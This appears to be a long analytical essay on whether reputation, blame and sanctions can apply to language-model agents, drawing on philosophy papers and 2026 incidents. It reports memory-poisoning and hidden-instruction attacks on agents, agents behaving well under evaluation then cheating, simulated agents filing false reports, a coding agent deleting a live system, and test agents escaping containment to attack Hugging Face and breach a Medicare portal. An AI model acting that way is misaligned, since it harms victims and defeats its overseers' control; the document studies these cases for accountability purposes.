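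Hu and colleagues overstate the theorem when they write that no Sybil-proof reputation function can exist for language-model agents, though they state it correctly elsewhere in the same paper. The theorem does apply to a public score that is the same for every reader and counts every account's ratings equally, which is how most people think of online review scores.

### Why language-model agents may be a special case

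Easily replaced names are a problem among human internet users too. Hu and colleagues argue that language-model agents have a deeper problem, because a reputation could not describe such an agent even if the agent kept its name. They draw eight preconditions for a working reputation system from biology, economics and computer science, and claim that four features of these agents undermine them. The table groups the preconditions by what they contribute.

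| What the system needs | Preconditions | Features that undermine them |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to hold the record | A lasting identity; a high price for a new one | Replaceable parts, easy copying |
| A record that predicts conduct | Consistent behaviour; repeated dealings with the same party; conduct that others can observe | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Consequences that change conduct | Memory on both sides; sensitivity to sanctions; onlookers who learn from the example | Detachable memory, easy copying |

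An AI agent's operator can change its model, instructions, tools or memory overnight and keep the name. The name may also cover several models that divide up the work. A web shop could earn good ratings with an expensive model, then switch to a cheap, error-prone one, and its customers would still see the old ratings.

An AI agent's *persona*, the character it presents, can change even when its parts do not. Hu and colleagues cite one experiment in which assigning a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. In another experiment they cite, models drifted from their trained character during ordinary conversation, and drifted about seven times as fast in conversations that resembled therapy or philosophical discussion.

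An agent's memory is *detachable* because the operator can edit or erase it. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which somebody adds a statement to an agent's context that it has served a sentence for misconduct. The agent may write remorsefully about its punishment, but only until the context resets. Outsiders can also tamper with stored memory. One attack used only ordinary queries and planted false memories in 98.2 per cent of attempts.

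Finally, *easy copying* lets an operator replace a punished agent with an identical one in seconds. It also lets an attacker imitate a trusted agent by training a second model on enough of the agent's answers. The attacker can then alter the imitation and offer it to customers who liked the original.

Hu and colleagues argue that these features together make reputation dangerous as well as unreliable. An agent can build up a record by completing thousands of trivial jobs in a few hours, then cheat on one big job. In the invented example above, the reputation was worth 200 because a newcomer needed 40 real jobs to catch up. If 40 trivial jobs are enough, the reputation protects the customer much less. An outsider can also hijack an honest agent by hiding instructions in text it reads, and the agent's good reputation then helps the attack spread.

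Hu and colleagues compare a language-model agent to a person with dissociative identity disorder, who may have two or more distinct personality states with memory gaps between them. Courts have never agreed on how to hold such a person responsible for what one state did. Unlike the agent, though, the person has one body throughout, and Hu and colleagues trace all eight preconditions to having a body that persists, suffers and can't easily be duplicated. They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents.

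### Firms, operators and records of things that feel nothing

A firm has no body and may replace all its staff, policies and premises over a few decades, yet customers still rely on its name. Hu and colleagues reply that a firm's reputation rests on people who do have bodies: shareholders who lose money, employees who lose jobs and executives who may face prosecution. This is a fair explanation of why firms protect their reputations. But if a firm can hold a reputation because somebody suffers when its record gets worse, then replaceable parts are not in themselves an obstacle. An AI agent whose operator depends on its reputation for income is in much the same position.

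Speed is a more important difference. A firm that replaced its whole staff overnight would attract attention, and the new staff would still have to learn the job from somebody. An operator can swap an agent's model between two orders without telling anyone.

Reputation may work even if an agent doesn't care about its record, as long as its operator does. Hu and colleagues accept this for most of today's commercial services, which have an identifiable operator, but they expect it to become less true in two stages. As agents delegate to other agents, the person at the end of the chain may take the blame for conduct he could neither see nor control. Later there may be nobody at the end of the chain, for instance when one agent starts another or an owner abandons an agent that keeps running. They point to agents on public blockchains that already control their own funds. This is a forecast about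 how common such agents will become, so it can't show that reputation fails for a web shop whose owner reads the reviews.

In the web shop, though, the sanction falls on the operator. He may respond to a bad month by correcting the agent's instructions, which improves the agent's conduct even though its ratings did not motivate it. Or he may open a second shop under a new name. As in Friedman and Resnick's model, his choice depends on how much he would lose by changing names.

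A record might also be useful just for predicting how an agent will behave. Hu and colleagues argue that model changes and drifting personas make it less reliable for this purpose too, but it can still be useful, depending on how often agents change. Suppose an operator has a 10 per cent chance each month of making a change that matters. A rating from three months ago then has a 73 per cent chance of describing today's agent, and a rating from a year ago has a 28 per cent chance. A sensible system would therefore give older ratings less weight. Hu and colleagues observe that some established methods for computing trust between software agents instead weight all past interactions equally.

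Another worry is that agents may behave well under evaluation and badly afterwards. Ratings are better than laboratory tests here because they come from the ordinary work that the customer wants to know about. But an agent could still be honest in small matters and wait to cheat in a large one, as human swindlers do.

The argument is weakest on sensitivity to sanctions. Hu and colleagues hold that a loss of reputation must hurt, and they cite brain scans in which social exclusion activates a region that also responds to physical pain. But neither formal model requires pain. Nowak and Sigmund's refusers die out because they collect fewer points, and Friedman and Resnick's players compare payoffs. An agent only needs to act differently when it expects a loss. A driver who has never been fined can still obey a sign that threatens a fine. A warning in an agent's context can work the same way,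 though the public goods experiments leave its reliability uncertain.

Hu and colleagues consider whether future agents might keep learning during use, which would let sanctions have a lasting effect. They object that such an agent's behaviour would keep changing, so its record would be less predictive. But an agent also has to change its behaviour in order to reform. Any target of sanctions has to be steady enough for its past to be informative and flexible enough to improve, and people meet both requirements imperfectly.

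They don't think better training solves the problem either. They accept that it may make an agent's persona more stable, but the operator can still replace the agent's parts, erase its memory or copy it entirely. Their larger concession is that big enough security deposits could in principle make fake identities unprofitable. They think this would replace reputation with economic regulation and leave the other three features unchanged.

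They also discuss RepuNet, a system in which simulated language-model agents successfully used reputations. They attribute its success to stable names, stable configurations and the absence of attackers. If they are right, reputations could also work on a platform that guaranteed those conditions, and the obstacle is more how people deploy language-model agents on the open internet than what the agents are.

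### What identity schemes tie the record to

Several groups are trying to give agents lasting identities. In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed *agent IDs*, similar to aircraft tail numbers. Each ID would include the agent's safety certificates, its deployer's name and its history of incidents. Hu and colleagues object that an operator can alter an agent without telling anyone, whereas an aircraft's body is stable and modifying it requires a new certificate. An ID would still help an investigator find the deployer, even if it is of little use in predicting the agent's behavior.

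"Know Your Agent" schemes borrow from the "Know Your Customer" rules that require banks to check who their customers are. The analogy suggests verifying the party behind an agent as well as the agent's name, in which case the record would again really belong to the operator.

ERC-8004 is a technical standard for registering agents on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that no single party controls). Quicknode's *What is ERC-8004?* describes its three registries. The first gives each agent a unique digital token that points to a description of it, the second collects customer feedback, and the third is for checks by independent validators. The feedback stays with the token, but owners can ordinarily transfer tokens of this type, and Monad, another blockchain project, advertises these identities as persistent and transferable. The owner of a well-rated agent could therefore sell its identity,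 and the buyer could use it for a different agent.

| Scheme | What anchors the identity | What can change behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | An identifier linked to the deployer | Model, instructions, tools and memory |
| Agent Cards in Google's A2A protocol | A description that the agent's provider writes | Everything, since the protocol deliberately hides how the agent works |
| NANDA, a registry of agents | Credentials and a named network address | Model, instructions, tools and memory |
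| ERC-8004 | A token on a blockchain | The whole agent, and possibly its owner |
| Configuration binding | One exact combination of parts | Nothing, because any change resets the record |

Hu and colleagues favour the approach in the last row, but as part of a system of monitoring and automatic restrictions that would make reputation unnecessary. Cryptography can in principle prove that an agent is running the declared model and instructions without revealing them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that how fine-grained the binding should be is unclear. If it covers the agent's memory, every new note resets the record, and an agent that remembers its customers never acquires a reputation. Each reset would also turn an established agent back into a newcomer, and Friedman and Resnick showed that newcomers are at a disadvantage when nobody can tell who is honest.

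*AgentReputation* (2026), a framework for agents that write, review and audit software, instead keeps a separate record for each kind of work an agent does and bases these records on explicit forms of verification. Software uses the records to decide, for instance, whether to accept a proposed change to a program. Checked work is harder to fake than praise, but the framework leaves several problems open, including how an agent with no record gets its first job and how to keep up with agents that learn to game the checks.

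ERC-8004 has the most evidence of actual use. The proposal dates from August 2025 and was still a draft when Eco's *What is ERC-8004?* described it in 2026. Live Bitcoin News reported that it went live on the main Ethereum network on 29 January 2026, after more than 10,000 agents had registered on a test network. Counts since then disagree widely. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)*, gives 1,172,447 registered services, while *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to extend the standard, gives about 200,000 agents on more than 23 blockchains. They may be counting different things at different dates. Large totals would be weak evidence of trust, because one would also expect them if new identities were easy to create.

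Feedback is a better measure, and there is little of it. *Trustless Agents Plus* reports about 194,000 pieces of feedback, or slightly less than one per agent. Even if customers had spread it evenly, most agents would have only one rating. According to Lehmann, anyone can leave a rating, so some may come from the agent's own operator. People have also entrusted agents with little money so far. Blockworks Research's *ERC 8004* estimates that agents manage about $69.8 million, compared with $13.3 billion in blockchain investment vaults generally.

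None of these figures shows whether a bad rating has ever cost an agent business. *Trustless Agents Plus* describes a more basic problem. Its author's agent runs on three blockchains, with a separate identity and score on each, and nothing on any of the blockchains proves that the three identities belong to the same agent. A bad rating on one would not affect the agent's scores on the other two.

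## Does it make sense to blame an AI agent?

A bad rating warns other customers, but a buyer who paid for ten bolts of linen and received eight will probably also blame somebody. Suppose she complains to the web shop, and the AI agent that runs it immediately explains that it counted two bolts already reserved for another customer, apologises, and promises to check the stock properly in future. Many human shopkeepers would reply less graciously. But unless the surrounding software saves this exchange and retrieves it later, the instance that handles the next order will have no record of the promise.

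Whether it makes sense to blame an AI agent depends on what blame is, which philosophers disagree about. Blame may be a judgement that somebody deserves to suffer for what they did, a demand that they answer for it, or a means of changing how they behave.

### What each kind of blame requires

Retributivists hold that wrongdoers should be made to suffer in proportion to their wrongdoing because they deserve it, whether or not the punishment does any good. John Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, explains that the target of punishment must have caused the harm and must have intended it or been reckless or grossly negligent about it. This requires mental states such as beliefs and intentions, and some philosophers add that these must be conscious.

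Danaher doubts that robots can deserve blame. He argues that we can speak of robots desiring things only by analogy, that successful programs such as chess computers don't work like human minds, and that even a humanlike program might be insensitive to moral reasons. The comparison with chess computers fits language models poorly, since they learn from human writing and can discuss in detail why it is unfair to give customers less than they paid for. Philosophers still dispute whether language models have the beliefs and intentions needed to deserve blame. *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* describes some who think that these models only simulate assertion and explanation, and others who accept that artificial systems can be a distinctive kind of agent without having minds like ours.

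Only whatever committed an offence can deserve the punishment for it. Someone who believes that language models have intentions would therefore still have to say whether the instance or the weights did the wrong in the web shop.

The second account goes back to *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), in which the philosopher P. F. Strawson examined attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. We take these attitudes towards people we deal with as participants in a relationship, and suspend them towards people we can only treat or manage. Many of his successors regard blame as a demand addressed to the wrongdoer. According to *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, such a demand makes sense only if its target can hear it, understand it and respond appropriately. We adjust how we deal with people who lack this capacity, such as small children.

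The web shop's agent seems to do well here. The complaint enters its context, it gives a relevant answer, and it can send the missing bolts. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* argues that we can judge one another's responsibility only by behaviour, and that certain robots could in principle pass a test based on performance. But the paper on authorship cites philosophers who argue that a system such as ChatGPT cannot perform a speech act that commits it to anything.

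The agent's promise shows why commitment matters, even without a theory of machine minds. It covers future orders, but instances of the agent that have never read it will handle them. An operator could fix this by storing the promise and supplying it with every order, so part of the objection concerns the software around the model. The agent's explanation raises a separate problem, because the reason a language model gives for a choice may not be what produced it.

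The third account justifies blame by its effects. *Find the Gap* draws on Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who argue that holding people responsible helps make them responsible. They call this justification *proleptic*, meaning that we treat someone as already having a capacity that our treatment helps them develop. Parents do this when they leave a teenager in charge of the house.

The simplest form of this account requires only sanction sensitivity. The buyer's complaint may well influence the agent for the rest of the conversation, but it won't affect later conversations without help from the operator or developer. Vargas and McGeer's version requires more, because a target of blame that only avoids complaints has not become more responsible.

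### How learning machines might leave nobody to blame

Andreas Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that when a machine that learns doesn't deserve blame, often no person behind it does either.

With ordinary products, he says, responsibility follows control. If somebody burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating instructions mark the boundary, because they tell the user what the product will do and so give her control over it. Matthias's argument that learning machines upset this arrangement runs roughly as follows:

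1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict or control what it does.
3. Such a machine will therefore sometimes cause harm over which nobody had enough control.
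4. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
5. There will therefore be more and more harms for which it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible.

The result is a *responsibility gap*, in which someone has been wronged but no one deserves blame. In an *accountability gap*, someone may well deserve blame but no one can make them answer for it, for example because the shop's owner has vanished.

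Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and the delay proves expensive. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but it can't use that proof to predict what one lift will do on a particular morning. It also can't remove all the errors in advance, because the system has to make some in order to learn.

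Today's language-model agents only partly fit this argument. Their weights normally stay fixed in use, so the model itself does not keep learning as the lifts do. But Matthias also describes two ways of losing control that don't depend on learning in use, and both apply to the web shop. A programmer cannot read what a neural network has learned the way she would read a list of rules, and an agent may act where its creator cannot see it or intervene in time.

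The argument is probably weakest where it infers that nobody is to blame for an act because nobody could predict it. Suppose tests show that the agent miscounts one order in 500, and the shop handles 10,000 orders a year. The operator can't know which orders will be short, but he can expect about 20 of them. If he could have had somebody count the bolts and chose not to, he had enough knowledge and control to deserve some blame. Matthias rejects statistics as an answer, because a good average does not guarantee that any particular act will be free of error. But he accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warnings. His responsibility gap therefore concerns individual errors more than the decision to use an error-prone machine.

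### The wish to punish when nobody deserves it

Danaher's concern is narrower than responsibility in general. He thinks the law can deal with compensation fairly easily. It can make companies pay for harm regardless of fault, or set up an insurance fund. The buyer's refund is worth the same whoever pays it. Deserved punishment is different, because it has to fall on somebody who is actually culpable. His argument has six steps:

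1. When an agent causes moral harm, people want to blame and punish the agent, or somebody responsible for it, on grounds of desert. Many philosophers think they are right to do so.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm.
3. People will therefore want to blame robots, or associated people such as manufacturers and programmers, in this way.
4. Neither the robots nor these people will be appropriate targets.
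5. If people look for a deserving target and there is none, there is a *retribution gap*.
6. Increasing use of robots will therefore create a retribution gap.

Danaher supports the opening claim about human psychology with evidence that every known society punishes, that people will pay to punish those who break group norms, and that they tend to fit the punishment to the offender's guilt. People who say they favour deterrence often punish according to what the offender deserves.

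Danaher allows exceptions to the claim that nobody is an appropriate target for blame. He accepts that some manufacturers will deserve it, for instance when a small team builds a simple robot, but he expects this to become harder to show as robots act more independently. A programmer who neither intended a harm nor was reckless about it is not culpable for it. These systems are also built by large teams, so any remaining blame may be divided among many people who each controlled very little.

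One proposal would fill the gap by treating the executives of robotics companies like military commanders, who answer for their troops. If the rule is announced in advance, executives know what responsibility they are accepting when they release a robot. Danaher thinks this might work but sees three problems. The rule can punish people who don't deserve it. His example is the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed after the Second World War for his troops' crimes, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of them. The rule might also discourage useful technology, and it suits large companies better than scattered groups of developers with no clear hierarchy.

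Danaher worries that people who want a culprit and can't find one may scapegoat somebody, or lose respect for a legal system that seems to let wrongs go unpunished. He doesn't object to robots or claim that the gap must be filled, and he also sees an opportunity for those who would like societies to rely less on retribution.

### Which premises the critics reject

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument in two cases. If responsibility for the harm can be traced to a person, we can hold that person responsible. If it can't, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, then there is no culprit to find and it is a mistake to demand one.

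This challenges Matthias's final step, which infers that if no person is responsible, there is a gap that society has to deal with. Matthias's own examples support Tigard's point. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, Matthias says that nobody is responsible and society absorbs the loss. Society could also absorb the loss when the lift strands the executive. Matthias's best reply is that a society can tolerate a few such accidents more easily than a growing class of them.

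Tigard's argument is less effective against Danaher, who already concedes that no deserving person goes unpunished in a retribution gap. Danaher's gap is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves. Telling people that their demand is mistaken doesn't make them stop wanting a culprit, although they might learn to control the desire.

*Find the Gap* disputes Matthias's opening premise, which makes responsibility depend on knowledge and control. We routinely hold people responsible even though they fall short on both. If every such shortfall removed responsibility, human responsibility would make no sense either. This argument doesn't show how much control is enough, but it shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims that a machine leaves its operator with too little.

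Christian List instead disputes that only individual people can be responsible. He argues in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that some organised groups are moral agents whose responsibility does not reduce to that of their members. On such views, a group is an agent if it has a decision procedure that lets it form and pursue aims in a reasonably rational way. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* gives the example of British Petroleum, which may be to blame for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill even if no particular employee is. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* describes Philip Pettit's view that each member may have a good excuse. For example, one may not have known about the harm, another may reasonably have thought she couldn't prevent it, and a third may have acted under pressure.

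List has since suggested that some AI systems may be similar enough to group agents to bear a form of responsibility themselves. This would contradict the part of Danaher's fourth step that rules out robots as appropriate targets. It would also close Matthias's gap by adding a candidate he did not consider.

An AI system is most comparable to a firm if it can take part in moral reasoning over time. A firm can receive a complaint, change its policy and hold its staff to the new policy next month, even if the staff has changed by then. The web shop's agent cannot do this on its own, because any new instruction that binds later instances comes from the operator. An agent with a protected memory and the authority to revise its own instructions would be closer to a firm.

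List does not assume that today's systems qualify. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* reports his view that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it is designed to be moral or if an agreement transfers liability to somebody else. The paper objects that the first condition is too demanding, because it is technically difficult to meet and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It adds that a transfer agreement can fill a responsibility gap only if there is an independent reason to hold the group in question responsible.

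Even if List is right about responsibility, Danaher doubts that blaming an artificial agent would satisfy people. After the 2008 financial crisis, many were unhappy with penalties that fell only on banks and wanted individual bankers punished. If blaming a company with offices, money and a public face doesn't satisfy people, blaming a web shop's agent may satisfy them even less.

### Do people want to punish AI systems?

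Danaher predicted that people would want to punish targets that are not suitable for punishment. Lima, Cha and colleagues tested this prediction in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), which reports two studies with 3,559 participants. In the main study, 3,315 US residents recruited online each read about a harmful act in medicine or war. The agent was an AI program, a robot or a human, and was either supervised or completely autonomous. Participants rated how responsible the agent was, how much it should be punished and how aware it was of its actions. The table gives average ratings on a four-point scale from 0 to 3.

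| Rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants wanted to punish the artificial agents less than the humans, but still substantially, even though they thought the agents were barely aware of what they had done. That is hard to reconcile with a judgement that the agents deserved punishment.

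Respondents also doubted that punishing an artificial agent would achieve much. On a scale from −2 to 2, they gave an average of −0.89 to the idea that it would serve retribution and −0.75 to the idea that it would deter the agent from future offences. They were more optimistic about reform, at 0.55, apparently because they thought such systems could learn from their mistakes. Most also opposed giving the agents assets or physical independence, which Lima and colleagues regard as preconditions for legal punishment.

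Participants who expected punishment to deter AI systems favoured more of it (a correlation of 0.34), as did those who expected it to serve retribution (0.28). Belief that punishment would reform the systems had almost no relation to the amount favoured (−0.02). Even the two positive correlations are modest, so most of the variation has other causes. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want to teach other humans that the act was wrong. Their question about deterrence covered only the agent itself.

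The study therefore supports Danaher's prediction that people will want to punish machines, but gives weaker support to his view that the motive is retribution. Participants may have misjudged their own motives, as people often do in research on punishment. A second, demographically representative sample of 244 gave similar results. However, a significant number of participants in the main study assigned no punishment to the artificial agents, and the descriptions were brief. The study also predates conversational agents that can argue their case and apologise.

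Research on the question is still scarce. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, reviewed work from psychology, law and computer science and found very little that directly measured a desire to punish AI, but much more on blame. In one experiment they cite, participants said that a robot knew harm would occur, and meant this literally.

Another experiment in their review measured behaviour instead of opinions. When a computer program gave participants an unfair share of a common fund, they gave up some of their own money so that the program would get less. Afterwards they recognised that money means nothing to a computer. This resembles the costly punishment in public goods games, except that the target could not lose anything it valued. If the same impulse is common outside the laboratory, people may be willing to sanction AI agents before they have any reason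 to think sanctions work.

Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which victims remain dissatisfied whatever the law does. Victims may feel that the developer is the wrong party to punish and that deleting the software is not punishment. Ungless and colleagues think researchers should find out what would satisfy victims, and perhaps help to provide it. But a ritual that satisfies people may not change the agent's conduct, and may draw attention away from those who could change it.

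### When blaming the agent protects people

In principle, a customer's anger at an AI agent does not reduce its operator's guilt. The paper that discusses British Petroleum notes that blaming a group neither implies that its members are blameworthy nor excuses them, and the same could hold for an agent and its operator. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* takes a stricter view, on which responsibility belongs entirely to the people who design the system and delegate tasks to it, so blaming the software would not reduce their guilt either.

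In practice, people may divide blame between a person and the agent that person relies on. *Hiding Behind Machines* reports a laboratory experiment that tested for this. Participants solved timed logic puzzles, then chose whether their own performance or an agent's would count. The result affected another player's payment but not their own. The agent was another person for some participants and an algorithm for others. Players could afterwards punish and reward one another, which allowed a comparison of how much people were punished for delegating to a human and to a machine when the outcome was the same. The study concludes that artificial agents may help people evade punishment.

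*It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports three studies of blame for clear moral violations, such as racial bias, that also involved programmers and companies. Two of the studies varied how much of a mind participants saw in the AI, and seeing more of a mind led them to blame it more. The studies also explored whether this encourages scapegoating. An agent that apologises fluently in the first person could plausibly have the same effect.

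Danaher points out that manufacturers could exploit these tendencies. In earlier experiments, people blamed robots more when the robots acted more independently and less when they explained what they were doing. A company that wanted its product to attract the blame would therefore have reason to make it humanlike, independent and opaque. Giving the agent legal status could serve the same purpose. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* predicts that companies selling or using AI agents will try to avoid liability, which could create pressure to make the agents legally responsible. Ungless and colleagues mention that Air Canada has already tried and failed to distance itself from its chatbot's output.

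Lima and colleagues' results suggest that blame may also shift between people. Their participants blamed the supervisor less when the artificial agent was completely autonomous, but blamed everyone else associated with the agent more, including the manufacturer. An operator who describes his agent as fully autonomous might therefore shift some blame to the developer. The same participants held all these parties responsible to a similar degree, so people do not seem to blame only the machine.

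A small shift in blame can still matter to a norm system. In the earlier linen example, the seller could save 60 by cheating, but he delivered honestly when he expected boycotts to cost him 72. If he uses an agent, and buyers who would have boycotted him instead blame the software and keep buying in a third of cases, his expected loss falls to 48. The threat of boycotts then no longer deters him from cheating, even though what he deserves and the size of the penalty are the same.

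### Useful blame without desert

The buyers can avoid this by directing their blame at whoever controls the next order. If the operator wrote the instructions, criticising only the agent is probably wasted effort. If the operator has no access to the weights and the agent miscounts in every shop that uses the same model, the complaint has to reach the developer as well. On the third account, blaming the agent is useful when it identifies the fault and reaches somebody who can correct it. Ungless and colleagues suggest that developers could build AI systems with a structured way to recognise ridicule and other social sanctions, and use this feedback to improve them. The feedback would need some check for false complaints, since the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations readily filed false reports to get rid of competitors.

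Blame as a demand can also work if the buyers address the agent and its operator together. The agent can supply the order records, explain the stock count and send the missing bolts. The operator can confirm that the explanation is correct and accept a commitment that will still bind the shop next month. This division of labour doesn't depend on whether the agent is sorry. It also fits Tigard's proposal to make technological systems more answerable in creative ways, which accepts that machines cannot answer for themselves as moral agents.

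Onlookers may learn from the blame even if its target does not. When a customer publicly criticises an agent for packing less than they paid for, other shopkeepers and any agents that read the complaint learn that buyers regard this as a breach. The agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' simulations similarly learned what the group disapproved of from a public record of sanctions against others. But if the shop loses no business after the complaint, onlookers could easily learn instead that giving short measure is safe when software does the packing.

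None of these uses requires the agent to deserve anything. That removes an objection to blaming agents, but it also removes a limit on punishing them. Retributivists forbid punishing the innocent or punishing anyone more than they deserve. A group that blames agents only for the effects blame has must set its own limit by considering who else would be affected. If the buyers got the model withdrawn because one shop had sent eight bolts, they would also close a hundred shops that had always sent ten.

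## Who is sanctioned today when an AI agent breaks a norm?

Buyers who want someone held responsible for the two missing bolts of linen can complain about the agent. They can also pursue the operator, the developer, or a tool provider whose stock-counting software gave the agent a wrong figure. The operator can blame the model, the developer can say the operator should have checked the orders, and the tool provider can cite a licence that excludes liability. If the buyers cannot effectively hold any of them responsible, they face an accountability gap, even if one of the three clearly deserves blame.

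*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, which can be a court, a regulator, a professional community or the press. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Accountability can therefore fail if nobody notices the wrong, nobody can find the actor, or the forum has no sanction that matters to the actor.

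### How blame moves along the chain

Operators have tried to pass blame to their software, and at least one has failed. Medsker and Virmani describe the case in *The accountability vacuum* (2026). Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline refused to honour what the chatbot had said. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. The case had one victim, one discrete loss, one obvious cause and a tribunal able to hear it. Medsker and Virmani warn against expecting the same result in general, because they think those conditions seldom coincide.

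Blame can also move from a company to one of its employees. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect in a cloud service but deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to user error, because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that the engineer had no way to interrupt the agent. They describe the engineer as a *moral crumple zone*, researcher M. C. Elish's term for a person who absorbs blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

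Amazon's explanation is probably true but incomplete. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, but Amazon also had a rule that two people must approve such changes, and it had never extended that rule to agents, which wasn't the engineer's decision. Medsker and Virmani argue that requiring a human to approve an agent's actions often creates another crumple zone, unless the reviewer knows why the agent proposes an action, has time to consider it and has the technical power to stop it.

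### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for about two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI both trained and deployed the agents, so it could not blame a separate operator. It also has money, a public name and control of the weights, which makes this a relatively easy case for accountability.

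Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, chose not to sue OpenAI. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that chief executive Clément Delangue instead asked OpenAI to release complete records of what the agents had done and to give researchers $100 million worth of computing power for new defences. He regarded the attack as a problem for the whole industry, but some security researchers disagreed and blamed human error in setting up the test. When Jacobs wrote, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request.

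Third parties were less forgiving. Fifteen US states jointly demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on two claims, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes. The first claim is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and allowing agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that the unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California law means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

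California is seeking court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on the claims yet. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

The fixed penalties alone would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. The complaint names two OpenAI entities and mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted each occasion as one violation, the total would be about 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of the 700 agents at Hugging Face, the total would be $3.5 million, a small fraction of what Delangue asked for. A court could count violations in other ways, but losing profits or having to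 change how it tests models would probably matter more to OpenAI.

The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state, and not all of the incidents were confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI had made only 27 of the incidents public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report based on NBC News. The chance of a sanction, *p* in the deterrence condition, therefore depends partly on what a company discloses about itself. Suing over disclosed incidents raises the loss *L*, but it may also lower *p* by giving other developers a reason to look less carefully for incidents. One remedy would be to penalise a company more for hiding an incident than for reporting it.

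None of these sanctions applied to the agents themselves. OpenAI restricted access to the research model involved, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The company says it has isolated its tests better, tightened network access and increased monitoring. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. These steps may well prevent another attack, and the pause took up the company's time. But pausing training or isolating tests better doesn't change a model's weights, so it doesn't make later copies less inclined to attack.

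### The Medicare portal in Australia

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed what its agents had done elsewhere and found an earlier breach. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that on 18 June an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

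Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing a department's generic address. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them later that month. Emails and text messages covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays and worries in Canberra too.

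OpenAI's main penalty so far has been criticism. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then told reporters that the breach was unacceptable and that the company had taken far too long to report it. He also announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why the government had missed the intrusion. Charges may be hard to sustain if they require intent. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles compared the agent to someone climbing a low fence and said nobody had asked it to. The breach had more tangible consequences for the government, which closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

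Public criticism may still improve how a company reports such incidents. A week before Albanese's announcement, OpenAI said it was introducing a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation. Given the timing, the Hugging Face attack is a more likely cause than anything Albanese said, but both episodes gave OpenAI reason to expect that staying silent would hurt the company.

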